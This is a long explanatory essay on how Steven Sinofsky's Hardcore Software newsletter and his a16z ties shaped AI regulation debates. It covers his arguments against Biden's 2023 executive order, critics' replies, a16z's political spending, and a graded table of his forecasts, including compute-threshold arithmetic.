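# The influence of Hardcore Software on AI policy debates, and how its forecasts fared

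## What is Hardcore Software, who reads it, and how is it tied to Andreessen Horowitz?

Hardcore Software is a Substack newsletter by Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive. It began in December 2020 as a memoir of the personal computer era. Since 2023 it has also carried essays against early regulation of artificial intelligence, the best known of which attacks the executive order on AI that President Biden signed that year. Sinofsky is a board partner at Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups and spends heavily to shape AI law. The essays therefore give the opinions of a veteran software engineer who also holds a position at one of the best-funded participants in the debate.

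### From memoir to AI policy

By his own account, Sinofsky joined Microsoft straight from graduate school, worked on programming tools, served as technical assistant to Bill Gates as the internet took off, and later led Office and then Windows. He ran the team behind Windows 7, which sold well, and Windows 8, which he calls ultimately unsuccessful. He left in 2012 and has since been an active investor with a16z, according to The Hustle's *Steven Sinofsky is writing his Microsoft story on Substack*. Most of the evidence in his policy writing comes from that career. He reasons about AI from the history of the microprocessor, the spreadsheet and the early internet, and he writes about government as a manager who worked through the largest antitrust case of his generation.

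The launch post of Hardcore Software traces the name to a Microsoft recruiting advertisement that Sinofsky had once answered. Chapters went out once or twice a week to paying subscribers, with a 75% discount on the honor system for anyone who found the price too high. In late 2022, after about 115 sections, *108. The End of the PC Revolution* concluded the story and announced that billing would end. Sinofsky kept the mailing list running for free essays on whatever interested him, which soon included regulation.

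| Post | Date | Title |
|---|---|---|
| 203 | 2023 | Software As Part of Everything Is Regulated…As Part of Everything |
| 205 | 2023 | Regulating AI: Is being proactive now the right first step? |
| 206 | 2023 | On Congressional Hearings On Artificial Intelligence (May 2023) |
| 207 | 2023 | When a Business Pleads to be Regulated |
| 211 | week of October 30, 2023 | Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk |
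| 215 | 2024 | Building Under Regulation |
| 241 | July 23, 2026 | Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is |
| 242 | August 30, 2026 | Armageddon by Anthropomorphism: On Security and the Frontier |
| 243 | September 29, 2026 | Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But… |

(Distillation, the subject of post 241, means training one AI model on the outputs of another.)

Sinofsky writes about policy intermittently. His *Sitemap* for 2023 lists thirteen posts, five of them about regulation. The 2024 list also has thirteen, but most are about product design, books and the everyday use of AI. From May 2025 until July 2026 he wrote about AI as a tool, a trade show, a trip to Somaliland and a new Mac, but not about AI law. He then published three policy essays in three months.

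### What the 2023 order required

The 2023 order, Executive Order 14110, required developers of the largest AI models to report to the federal government. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. The order also covered computing clusters whose machines sat in one data center, exchanged data at over 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would need 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to train a model at the 10^26 threshold. Most of the rest of the order directed government agencies to write studies, guidance and recommendations on subjects including weapons risks, immigration of AI specialists, civil rights and consumer protection. In Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive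 Order is the Real AI Risk*, Sinofsky gives the agencies' deadlines as 100, 180 or 270 days and counts 29 senior officials involved in the effort. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Biden's executive order defined AI very broadly. Naked Capitalism's *Biden's Weak and Patchy Executive Order "Regulating" AI* (2023) cited an analysis by the accounting firm EY, which read the definition as covering any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, and joked that a modern washing machine might qualify. Truth on the Market's *Biden's AI Executive Order Sees Dangers Around Every Virtual Corner* (2023) raised a similar worry about the order's separate category of "dual-use" models, which someone could use to cause serious harm. But the order's reporting duty started at 10^26 operations, far beyond anything a washing machine performs.

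### How many people read it

Sinofsky does not appear to have published a subscriber figure. In the comments on his essay about serializing the memoir, a reader of Hardcore Software remarked on his "large subscription" and asked how he had built it, but the thread gives no number. The comments show that the early audience included former Microsoft colleagues, product managers, people who grew up with the machines he describes, and other writers thinking of serializing a book. They also suggest that a subscriber count would overstate how many people read the chapters. One career product manager, who had signed up at the start and felt "right in the target audience", admitted being unable to get through them because they were too long.

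Reaction counts are the only public numbers, and they are low for the policy essays. Sinofsky's archive page shows likes for the twelve posts from May 2025 to September 2026. The three policy essays, posts 241, 242 and 243, drew 30, 33 and 17 likes. A March 2026 post about a new Mac, in which he looks back on Windows 8 with some melancholy, drew 113. Of the twelve, only the Somaliland travel piece, with 13, got fewer likes than all three policy essays. Readers seem to respond less to regulation than to AI in general, since a post on a research paper about the limits of AI reasoning got 84 likes and one on writing with AI got 93.

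That inference should carry little weight. People who read by email can do so without clicking "like", a congressional aide has less reason to click it than a Windows enthusiast does, and the newest posts have had the least time to collect likes. An essay with 17 likes could still matter if someone influential read it. At least one reader appears to have used the essays professionally. Mark Neely, who advises companies on AI governance from Sydney, summarized post 243 in *AI regulation* nine days after it appeared (Neely, 2026). He concluded from its history of encryption controls that executives should spend the next year enforcing existing law and deciding who answers for each AI agent's actions.

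### Who passed it on

Post 211 owes much of its reach to Stratechery, Ben Thompson's subscription newsletter about the strategy of technology companies. In the week of the order, Thompson published *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*. It quotes two long passages from Sinofsky's post, one on how committees had assembled the order and the other its closing paragraphs. Thompson called the post excellent, urged his readers to read it, and introduced the second quotation with "I fully endorse Sinofsky's conclusion". A commenter on post 211 reports signing up after reading Thompson's excerpts.

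Thompson used the essay to support his own argument. He had counted the signatories of a May 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and found 81 from Google, 30 from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic and seven from Microsoft, but none from Apple or Amazon. He concluded that the companies ahead in AI were the ones most invested in alarming Washington, and that one should always examine the motives of a self-interested actor. He did not apply that test to Sinofsky, and the article never mentions that Sinofsky, its main source, works with a venture firm whose startups the order might burden.

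Naked Capitalism, a finance and politics blog, quoted the same early passage of post 211 that November. Its post argued, as the title shows, that the order did too little, so it quoted Sinofsky as an example of Silicon Valley opinion and not as an ally. In January 2025 the technology and politics publication Pirate Wires reprinted Sinofsky (2025) on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI lab whose cheap models had just unsettled American investors. The reprint described him as an investor, an engineer and the former head of Office and Windows, and credited Hardcore Software as the original publisher.

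These outlets share an audience of founders, investors, engineers and people who follow them. Some policymakers no doubt read Stratechery too, but as far as is known, Sinofsky's writing spread mostly within the technology industry, where many readers already shared his suspicion of the order.

### Sinofsky on a16z's own channels

Sinofsky's largest platform may now be a16z's. *Death of Software. Nah* (Sinofsky, 2026), which argues against the idea that AI would kill the software business, appeared on the firm's website on February 6, 2026. Hardcore Software published its version on February 11.

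In the summer, the firm's podcast covered regulation in two episodes. In *Ben Horowitz* (Horowitz, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), posted on July 26, the firm's cofounder defended open-source AI models against a growing push to restrict them. *Steven Sinofsky* (Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini, 2026), subtitled "AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet", followed a day later with the same two hosts. Its summary covers the precautionary principle (the view that a technology that might cause serious harm should be restricted until it is shown to be safe), open source, competition with China, and the reach of existing law. Both episodes came out within four days of post 241, the newsletter's essay on distillation, which Horowitz also discussed. The timing looks like a campaign, though several people at one firm may simply have been talking about that month's news.

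The page for a16z's episode *What Running Windows at Microsoft Taught Steven Sinofsky About Apple* (2026) gives Sinofsky's title as board partner and links to five other episodes with him, including "AI Safety Language Is Destroying the Debate". Sinofsky's home page recommends the newsletter of the firm's startup program, a16z speedrun, and links to an archive of Marc Andreessen's old blog.

The notice beneath a16z's podcasts and essays attributes the views in them to "individual a16z personnel" and not to the firm. Post 211 ends with a disclaimer that the opinions are solely Sinofsky's and that nothing in the essay is investment advice. It does not mention his role at a16z. He still has a financial interest. *Boz to the Future Episode 17*, an interview by Meta's technology chief, introduced him as spending most of his time investing, advising and sitting on boards, and rules that burden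 new AI companies are bad for people who do that work. This is no reason to dismiss his arguments, but Thompson's advice about self-interested actors applies to him as much as to the people who signed the extinction statement.

### The Little Tech Agenda

The firm set out its political program in July 2024, eight months after post 211. In *The Little Tech Agenda*, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) call startups "little tech" and large established companies "Big Tech." They argue that a new company's only advantage over incumbents with brands, customers and money is that it can start from scratch. Once a company becomes dominant, they say, it seeks regulatory capture, meaning laws and rules that protect its position and that startups cannot overcome, which leads to government-enforced monopolies and then stagnation. Since they regard bad policy as the greatest threat to startups, they promise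 to support politicians who favor little tech and oppose those who do not, regardless of their party or other positions.

Sinofsky's essay on the order also warns that regulation favors large incumbents. He imagines IBM writing rules for databases in the 1970s that set a size limit for everyone else, and he argues that only the largest companies could deal with 29 federal officials. Collin McCune, a16z's head of government affairs, wrote that regulation is a moat and the incumbents are already inside. In *The Precautionary Empire*, McCune (2025) also agrees with Sinofsky that existing law covers most harmful uses of AI and that early regulation would have damaged the internet. On the firm's show, a16z's policy staff have described its position as regulating harmful use but not model development.

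McCune and Sinofsky don't agree on everything. McCune accepts that AI needs some "smart rules that reflect AI's unique traits", while Sinofsky's 2023 essay objects to treating AI as a special case at all, because insurers, lawyers and cautious professions would seize on the label. Sinofsky also objected at length to the use of an executive order, arguing that it escapes the debate and accountability of legislation and that the next president can reverse it. That objection applies to presidents of either party, but McCune, writing after Trump's return to office, praised the new administration's AI Action Plan, which also came from the executive branch.

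It is hard to tell from the dates who influenced whom. Post 211 came before the Little Tech Agenda, so Sinofsky was not repeating it. But Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World", published in June 2023, had already warned that companies would use sincere safety advocates as cover to get rules that suited them. People who invest together and talk often could be expected to arrive at similar views, probably without anyone needing to tell the others what to say.

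Mike Masnick, who runs the technology-policy site Techdirt, doubts that the agenda is sincere. In June 2026 he pointed out that Andreessen has sat for years on the board of Meta, a large company, and argued that the founders wanted access and power. He cited, among other evidence, their complaint on a 2024 podcast that Biden would not meet them. In the same passage, though, they said they had met the White House chief of staff, the national security adviser, the commerce secretary, and members of Congress from both parties.

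### The firm's political spending

The firm backs the agenda with money. In January 2026 Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, wrote that a16z was spending tens of millions of dollars on AI policy, had helped launch a $100 million super PAC, had seen former partners take important government posts, and had successfully pushed for an executive order against state AI laws. Tyler Johnston writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group and a firm critic of a16z. (A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections so long as it does not coordinate with candidates.)

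The super PAC network, Leading the Future, aimed to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), published in The Intercept, tracks the spending, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarizes the results. Leading the Future and its rival Public First, which favors regulation, together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had written a state bill on AI safety. McCune had attacked that bill by name a year earlier. Bores lost in June.

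The network became more cautious in the general election. By October 26 it had spent $7.4 million on those races, and only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested races. It had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) put the combined spending of crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million and found that most of the money in competitive races had backed losing candidates.

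None of these totals is for a16z alone. White's tracker in *Tech Influence Watch* showed $526.6 million in contributions for the 2026 cycle, but that covers crypto and AI companies and their associates as a whole. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* counted $7.5 million in federal lobbying by OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia in the third quarter of 2026, up 61% from a year earlier, but did not include a16z. A critic's figure of "tens of millions" remains the best available estimate for the firm's own effort.

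### Traces among policymakers

No citation of Hardcore Software has come to light in testimony, hearing records, comments filed with agencies, or officials' posts, where direct influence on policy might appear. This does not establish that none exists, because such records are enormous and staff rarely name the newsletters they read.

Similar arguments did reach Congress. In March 2024, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told a House committee that the order would add regulatory burdens to AI and to software development in general (Chilson 2024, *Chilson Testimony*). He could have reached that view from the order alone, and its likeness to post 211 is no evidence that he got it there. Trump revoked the order, as Sinofsky wanted, but that isn't evidence of Sinofsky's influence either, because a whole political party and much of the technology industry wanted the same thing.

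The essays could plausibly have reached officials. Sriram Krishnan, a former a16z partner who joined the White House as an AI adviser in 2025, has been a guest of the same podcast hosts as Sinofsky, and a conversation in that circle would leave no public record. But a16z's closeness to government makes the newsletter's effect harder to isolate. An official who repeated Sinofsky's case about incumbents might have heard it from Andreessen or Horowitz in a meeting, from McCune, or from a candidate whom Leading the Future had supported. Thompson's endorsement shows that people read post 211 and agreed with it, but so far nobody has found an official who acted differently because of it, which would be needed to credit the essay with a change in policy.

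## What does it argue about regulating AI, and how have critics answered?

Sinofsky made his fullest case in post 211, his essay on the 2023 order. Few people have answered him by name. Those who did were mostly technology writers, and no safety researcher appears to have done so. But Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who writes about AI risk, and Samuel Hammond, an economist, both answered the same arguments when other people made them. At the end of his essay, Sinofsky recommends Mowshowitz's analysis of the order, though the two interpreted it in almost opposite ways.

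### Regulating inventions before they cause problems

Reading the order, Sinofsky imagined a 1970s government that feared electronic calculators would put mathematicians out of work and so capped the speed of microprocessors. He also imagined it limiting how many computers could join a network. In reality, although many books and films had already warned about dangerous machines, officials funded new inventions and, as he puts it, "regulated problems we knew about not inventions we hoped to not have".

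A better example comes from Sinofsky's own career. When Microsoft began its Trustworthy Computing program, the PC was about twenty years old and everyone knew how its security failed. A 1990 rule requiring all software to accept security patches would have been impossible to follow, because the industry lacked the connections and testing tools, and patching was unreliable. Sinofsky thought the AI of 2023 was about as mature as the PC of 1990, so a law against hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact) would have worked about as well as a 1990 law against bugs. This is a serious argument, since a rule can only usefully require what engineers know how to do.

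Ian Betteridge, a British technology journalist, rejects Sinofsky's premise, calling it a Silicon Valley myth that innovation is always good and should never be regulated. Nick Heer quotes his reply at length in *On Steven Sinofsky’s Post on Regulating A.I*, on the blog Pixel Envy. Betteridge says that nobody can get a permit to run an experimental reactor in the middle of a city, and that experimental chemistry in a garage is illegal. He thinks all of these rules are justified even though they stifle innovation. He adds that the industry created the hype about AI changing the world, so it should get used to "a little stifling too".

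Sinofsky could reply that people know what radiation and explosions do, so reactors and garage chemistry count as "known problems" under his distinction. He also draws the opposite lesson from nuclear physics, arguing that the United States has many warheads and few power plants because the government chose how to use the atom. But waiting for a problem to become known makes sense only if society can survive the first failure. The order listed biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and AI that evades human control. He grants that these concerns are legitimate but answers that the internet already helps people do such things. Society can wait for a spreadsheet to go wrong and then fix it, but it may not be able to do that with a pathogen, and the history of databases doesn't show which of the two AI will resemble.

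He is also inconsistent about whether any problems existed in 2023. He writes near the end of the essay that there were "no in-market products" and so no problems with them, just after discussing AI products that had been on the market for less than a year.

His imaginary regulators also impose limits, whereas the order let a company continue training its model once it had reported it. Zvi Mowshowitz read the whole order and concluded in *On the Executive Order* (2023) that it mostly demanded reports, "almost entirely from within the government". A closer parallel would be a 1975 rule requiring IBM to notify the Commerce Department whenever it built an unusually large computer, which might have been pointless but seems unlikely to have prevented the PC.

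Sinofsky feared that the reports would lead to restrictions. Mowshowitz concedes much of this in *Reactions to the Executive Order*, his roundup of responses, where he calls slippery-slope arguments usually valid and says that the ability to interfere with AI capabilities is ultimately the point. So the order's opponents were right about what some of its supporters wanted. The two sides disagree about whether such limits would be disastrous or necessary, which depends on how dangerous future models turn out to be.

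Heer argues that one can discount the developers' warnings, dislike executive orders and still agree with Betteridge that AI needs some guardrails. He also points out that "AI" covers very different things, and he thinks self-driving cars need oversight while facial recognition needs much more aggressive regulation. Sinofsky cites the same two technologies as examples of regulation holding back useful products. Heer doesn't say which guardrails he wants, or when, but his distinction helps show the limits of the comparison with 1990, which suits language models that get facts wrong but not facial recognition, where people mostly worry about what happens when the technology works.

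By 2026 Sinofsky was relying more on encryption, an example that involved actual rather than imagined rules. In 2023 he had recalled the T-shirt printed with encryption code that the government classed as a munition, and had argued that secure online commerce might not exist if officials had not backed down. In the summary of post 243, he includes encryption in a history of the US government both controlling and abusing technologies. The summary of his July 2026 a16z podcast episode argues that governments are rushing to regulate AI before they fully understand it. He had said much the same in 2023, when the products were new. Neither the 2023 essay nor the podcast summary offers a test for when governments would understand enough.

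### Regulatory capture

Sinofsky set out his theory of capture in a thread in spring 2023, which became post 207. *Regulatory capture* argues that companies usually fight regulation or try to soften it, so people should ask why when a leading company requests rules. Sinofsky says the company does so out of hubris, believing that it has a huge lead, which rules written with its help will protect, and that it knows where the technology is going.

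He thinks leaders are usually wrong about the second point. In 1982 AT&T settled an antitrust case by giving up its local telephone companies and keeping long distance, which it thought was the future. Neither side paid much attention to mobile phones, and AT&T gave up the wireless market. In 1998 the government wanted Microsoft to remove the browser from Windows but did not object to including the basic internet protocols, although these had been an expensive add-on a few years before. Microsoft's own plans for the browser also turned out to be wrong.

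These stories support his claim that nobody can predict technology better than they support his claim about capture. AT&T got the settlement it wanted and lost the next market anyway. (The web developer Baldur Bjarnason dismissed Sinofsky in a single line, recalling him as someone who had once argued that the AT&T breakup was bad for the technology industry. That note, Bjarnason's *Ian Betteridge*, is one of the few direct responses to post 211, but the thread makes a different point.)

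In post 211 Sinofsky applied the theory to the compute threshold. He had "no idea" where the numbers came from, but guessed that people who had testified before Congress had picked limits that would not affect their own plans. He argued that startups could not deal with the order's 29 officials because few can manage even the standard security and privacy certifications needed to sell software.

Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation gave a House subcommittee nearly the opposite account that December, in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond* (Hammond, 2023). He had many complaints about slow government, but he praised the threshold for singling out the few companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at any task) and leaving the vast majority of research alone. No company had yet deployed a model large enough to qualify. He called this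 approach roughly the inverse of the European Union's AI Act, which in his view imposed blanket rules on a whole sector. In a post that Mowshowitz's roundup reproduces, he had already written that the threshold "*is* the light-touch approach".

That seems a good answer to the charge that the reporting rule shut out startups. A company that can't afford 10^26 operations has nothing to report, and the paperwork costs little compared with the computing for a company that can. The roundup also cites the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who favor open models and noted that the threshold was well above the computing used by any open-source project so far. Most of the 29 officials' work under the order was writing reports for one another.

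Sinofsky also objected to the numbers themselves, comparing them to a law that fixed the size of a spreadsheet at 255 rows because early machines had that limit. Hammond agreed that dangerous abilities do not necessarily correspond to computing power, which he called the threshold's main shortcoming, but noted that the order required the commerce secretary to update the technical conditions as needed. Officials can also use such discretion to widen a rule, and Hammond himself urged Congress to guard against mission creep.

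The question of motive is harder to settle. Casey Newton, who writes the technology newsletter Platformer, answered Sinofsky the week of the order in *The case for a little AI regulation*. He argued that not every safety rule amounts to capture and that even challengers to the leading companies were asking the government to intervene. Unlike Thompson, he told readers about Sinofsky's position at a16z. Almost three years later, in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton (2026) granted that AI companies are flawed messengers, open to charges of marketing and regulatory capture, but still thought people should take their warnings seriously. He was writing just after Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views, and someone who quits has less to gain from rules that protect the company. Newton also describes existential risk as once a fringe obsession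 of Bay Area rationalists, which is not an obvious way to protect a market. Newton's fiancé works at Anthropic, so neither he nor Sinofsky is disinterested.

In October 2026 Brad Smith, the president of Sinofsky's former employer Microsoft, said that AI faces fewer safety rules than milk and called for global regulation with incident reports and an emergency brake, according to Revell (2026), in *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*. By the logic of post 207, this kind of plea deserves distrust. But distrusting Smith doesn't settle whether incident reports would be useful, or whether a small company could afford them.

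The capture argument fits the 2026 dispute over distillation better. Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed the US government to act against Chinese companies that distilled their models, and that Trump officials threatened sanctions. Both companies stood to benefit if cheaper rivals lost access to their outputs. In the summary of post 241, Sinofsky calls the arguments for intervention short-sighted and technically weak, and he apparently sees them as another attempt at capture. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert makes a narrower case in Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. He agrees that some Chinese labs hack or jailbreak their way to more data and that stopping them matters, but he fears that the phrase "distillation attacks" will give a bad name to a technique that much ordinary research and business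 depends on.

After disclosures in February 2026 documented distillation on an industrial scale, Just Security published an article recommending that the government respond in phases, using established legal authorities. That is awkward for Sinofsky, because he recommends relying on existing law for AI in general.

### Existing law and the uses of AI

Sinofsky says he has long argued that existing regulation covers every use of AI. A doctor who makes a bad diagnosis cannot blame the computer, and discrimination is illegal whether or not it involves software. In the 2023 thread he asked which uses had no rules yet, listed drug discovery, home loans and policing as uses that already had them, and doubted that it made sense to regulate a language model at all. He makes an exception for privacy, where he wants stronger laws, especially for the government.

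Newton explained this view with an analogy he called "entirely too glib". In it, someone has just invented the hammer. The government could license every buyer, or it could let anyone buy a hammer and punish assault. Most people don't hit each other with hammers, so the second policy works and people build more.

Most of the order's later sections already deal with particular uses, as Mowshowitz points out, and Sinofsky himself found the part on consumers, patients and students to be largely routine government work. The dispute is about general-purpose models, where Mowshowitz has a strong reply. Once a developer releases the weights of a sufficiently capable model, anyone can modify it, and someone will try everything it makes possible, including what the law forbids. To police uses, the government would have to check the commands that people give to models on their own computers, which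 would be far more intrusive than watching a few enormous training runs. Liability works on doctors because they are identifiable, licensed and insured, but a stranger who has downloaded and altered a model may be none of these.

Sinofsky's essay contains two possible replies. Publishing a model may count as speech, as encryption advocates argued about their code, and restrictions at home could hand the technology to companies in other countries. Neither argument shows that application rules would work on a dangerous open-weight model, but both are reasons to want good evidence of danger before restricting one. There wasn't much evidence in 2023, and Mowshowitz, who argued for monitoring training runs because of future models, agreed that the models of the time posed no such threat.

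In August 2026 Sinofsky extended his argument to computer security. According to the summary of post 242, AI changes the speed and scale of the problem but not its fundamental nature. But a change of scale can be enough to break an institution. Hammond gave the example of AI agents that file and appeal requests for government records. Every request would be legal, yet together they could overwhelm an agency. Hammond wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, not Congress to restrict models, so he and Sinofsky may not be far apart on policy. Still, his example is hard to reconcile with the idea that rules against misuse are enough.

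### Executive orders and accountability

Sinofsky complains that executive orders escape legislative scrutiny, including scrutiny of their definitions. Lawmakers debate definitions on the record, which courts can later consult, but this order took its definition of AI from a 2020 law that funded research. He argues that a loose definition in a spending bill wastes some money, but in a regulation it determines what officials can restrict. He says the order's definition would have covered a 1981 spreadsheet that gave stock-trading advice. He compares working under orders that each new president reverses to building a product under constant threat of a reorganization.

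Chilson added in his 2024 testimony that the order was 88 times as long as the median executive order. Only two executive orders were longer, a 1951 manual for courts-martial and its 1980 update.

Sinofsky overstates the limits on challenging an executive order when he writes that opponents cannot contest the constitutionality of its contents, only whether the president exceeded a specific authority. Opponents of Trump's 2017 travel ban, which he mentions in the same essay, argued in court that it violated the First Amendment. Otherwise, critics have disputed his argument about the use of an executive order less than his other arguments. Heer allowed that one could fault the mechanism. The AI order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over private industry, and Hammond called this possibly controversial but warranted. Mowshowitz welcomed the threshold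 but thought the habit of invoking that law was terrible.

Sinofsky complained in 2023 that an administration was using an order to do what the legislature had not, and an objection to procedure ought to apply to every president. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws closely matches that complaint, because he signed it after Congress had rejected preemption. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) quotes the order's explanation that the administration had to act "until such a national standard exists". On June 2, 2026, another order set up a government review of advanced models before release, which HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) describes as voluntary on paper. Ten days later the administration barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, and it lifted the ban within three weeks, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s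 latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The ban was an export-control directive, not an executive order, but it would affect a company planning a product in almost the same way.

No title or summary in Sinofsky's archive from May 2025 to September 2026 mentions any of these actions. On December 11, the day of the Axios report, he published his list of books of the year. He posted nothing between March 11 and July 11, 2026.

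Other opponents of AI regulation did speak up. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach* praised the June order for rejecting formal licensing but raised concerns about the government's growing role in choosing "trusted partners". The newsletter Out of Control had opposed a licensing agency for AI, and its *What’s Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* warned that the action against Anthropic might lead to something far worse. Birchtree's *The Trump admin suddenly wants to regulate AI models* quoted Ben Thompson's 2023 criticism of Biden with the president's name removed, as if it were about Trump's plans, and asked whether Thompson would object as loudly again.

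Sinofsky has been fairly consistent on substance. He attacked intervention against distillation in the same week that the Trump administration accused the Chinese company Moonshot of it, as Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported, and he warned against government control of AI while a Republican was president. He seems to have dropped only his complaint about procedure, at least in the newsletter. According to the Midas Project's Tyler Johnston, a16z had pushed for the December order. Sinofsky may have had other things to write about, and silence is weak evidence of bias. But in 2023 he told readers who distrust unelected officials that executive orders "should be a major red flag", and those readers might have expected him to write at least briefly about Trump's.

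## Which of its forecasts about regulation held up?

Five claims in post 211 of Hardcore Software depended on later events, so they can be graded. Most of the essay can't be graded this way. For example, the imagined regulators who cap calculator speeds are an analogy, and Sinofsky's hope that optimism will prevail is a value judgment, so neither could turn out false. The table gives each of the five claims partly in his words, with an outcome that would have counted against it and a verdict as of early December 2026.

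| Claim from 2023 | What would have counted against it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Presidents reverse their predecessors' orders, so innovators face "a constant threat of a reorg" | The next president keeps the order | Held |
| Within 270 days agencies will send "a slew of recommendations to curtail the use of AI tools" | Agencies mostly send guidance, or advise against restrictions | Failed |
| Fixed compute limits will age badly and "would not impact the trajectory" of the leaders | The limit stays useful for years, or slows the leaders | Mixed |
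| The order will leave "even open-source advocates" having to litigate | Officials leave open-weight models alone, or defend them | Mixed |
| The government may treat AI as it once treated encryption | Officials never put such controls on an AI model | Held |

Only the second claim has a deadline. The last two are warnings about where the order might lead, so they are easier to fulfill and are weaker evidence of good forecasting when they come true.

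### The order lasted 448 days

President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, within hours of taking office (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*). Sinofsky had pointed out that Trump and then Biden each reversed several of his predecessor's orders on his first day. The prediction was fairly easy, though he made it a year before the election, and a Democratic victory would probably have saved the order.

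Some of the work begun under Biden survived. The AI Safety Institute, which his administration announced the same week as the order, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation under Trump. In 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with leading AI companies to test their models there before release.

Policy also changed abruptly under the same president. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the White House invited the heads of five AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in May 2026, then canceled about three hours before the ceremony, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning. The paper discusses a 90-day review of new models before release, but the order Trump signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. A company preparing for the review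 would have had to change its plans twice in two weeks.

### What the agencies delivered

The 270 days ended on July 26, 2024. Four days later, the Commerce Department published the report on open-weight models requested in the order. The report dealt with one of Sinofsky's main fears. The department found too little evidence to justify restricting the models then available, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if the evidence changed.

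Much of the other work was guidance that did not bind companies. The National Institute of Standards and Technology published voluntary advice on managing the risks of generative AI, and the White House budget office told agencies how to handle their own use of it.

Sinofsky was partly right. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers trained large models. That September it proposed quarterly reports from developers above the compute threshold. Both rules were still proposals when Trump took office, although the department had already used its emergency powers to demand some reports. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* counts only two main categories of regulation in the 2023 order, for AI companies and cloud companies, and calls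 both small compared with what Trump has since put in place. The Center is a liberal think tank critical of Trump, but its count fits the Commerce Department's proposals.

Hardcore Software wrongly forecast "a slew of recommendations to curtail the use of AI tools". Two proposed reporting rules don't amount to that, and the advice on open-weight models was against curtailing their use.

### The compute threshold

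A common rule of thumb estimates the computing needed to train a language model as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction, a multiplication and an addition. It takes part in about four more when the training program works backward from the error to correct the model. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion tokens, therefore needs 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, just over the order's limit.

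Few developers were near that limit in 2024. Llama 3.1, the large open-weight model that Meta released that July, had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same formula, its training took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, or 38% of the limit.

Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was probably the first publicly known model to exceed the limit. The research group Epoch AI estimated that its training took several times 10^26 operations. The release came less than sixteen months after Biden signed the order and four weeks after Trump revoked it, so xAI must have done most of the training while the order was in force. Sinofsky was right that the limit would not hinder the leaders. But he had also expected the rules to protect incumbents from new companies, and xAI was founded in 2023. xAI had raised billions of dollars, so it was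 hardly little tech, but no company without billions would have trained such a model anyway.

The limit was meant to catch the next generation of models, so their crossing it doesn't show that it aged badly. Capable models that stay below it would be a more serious problem. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens therefore took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3% of the limit, yet it was the model behind the products that alarmed investors a month later. Size has remained a poor guide to capability since. In November 2026 the Chinese company Z.AI released a model built on one with 750 billion parameters and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model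 development* (2026). Sinofsky had warned that programmers would find ways around any fixed number, and they did, though mainly to save money.

Lawmakers still kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed that December, both use it to define a frontier model. SB 53 also counts the computing a developer uses for later modifications and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The version of RAISE that passed the legislature also covered some models distilled from larger ones. These additions suggest that the drafters saw some of the same weaknesses as Sinofsky and thought they could fix them.

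Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), drops the compute threshold. Instead, agencies develop a classified test of what models can do in cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". This addresses the complaint about hard-coded limits, since officials can change the test as models change. But a startup could use simple arithmetic to work out whether it had to send Biden's Commerce Department a report, and it cannot run the classified test on its own models.

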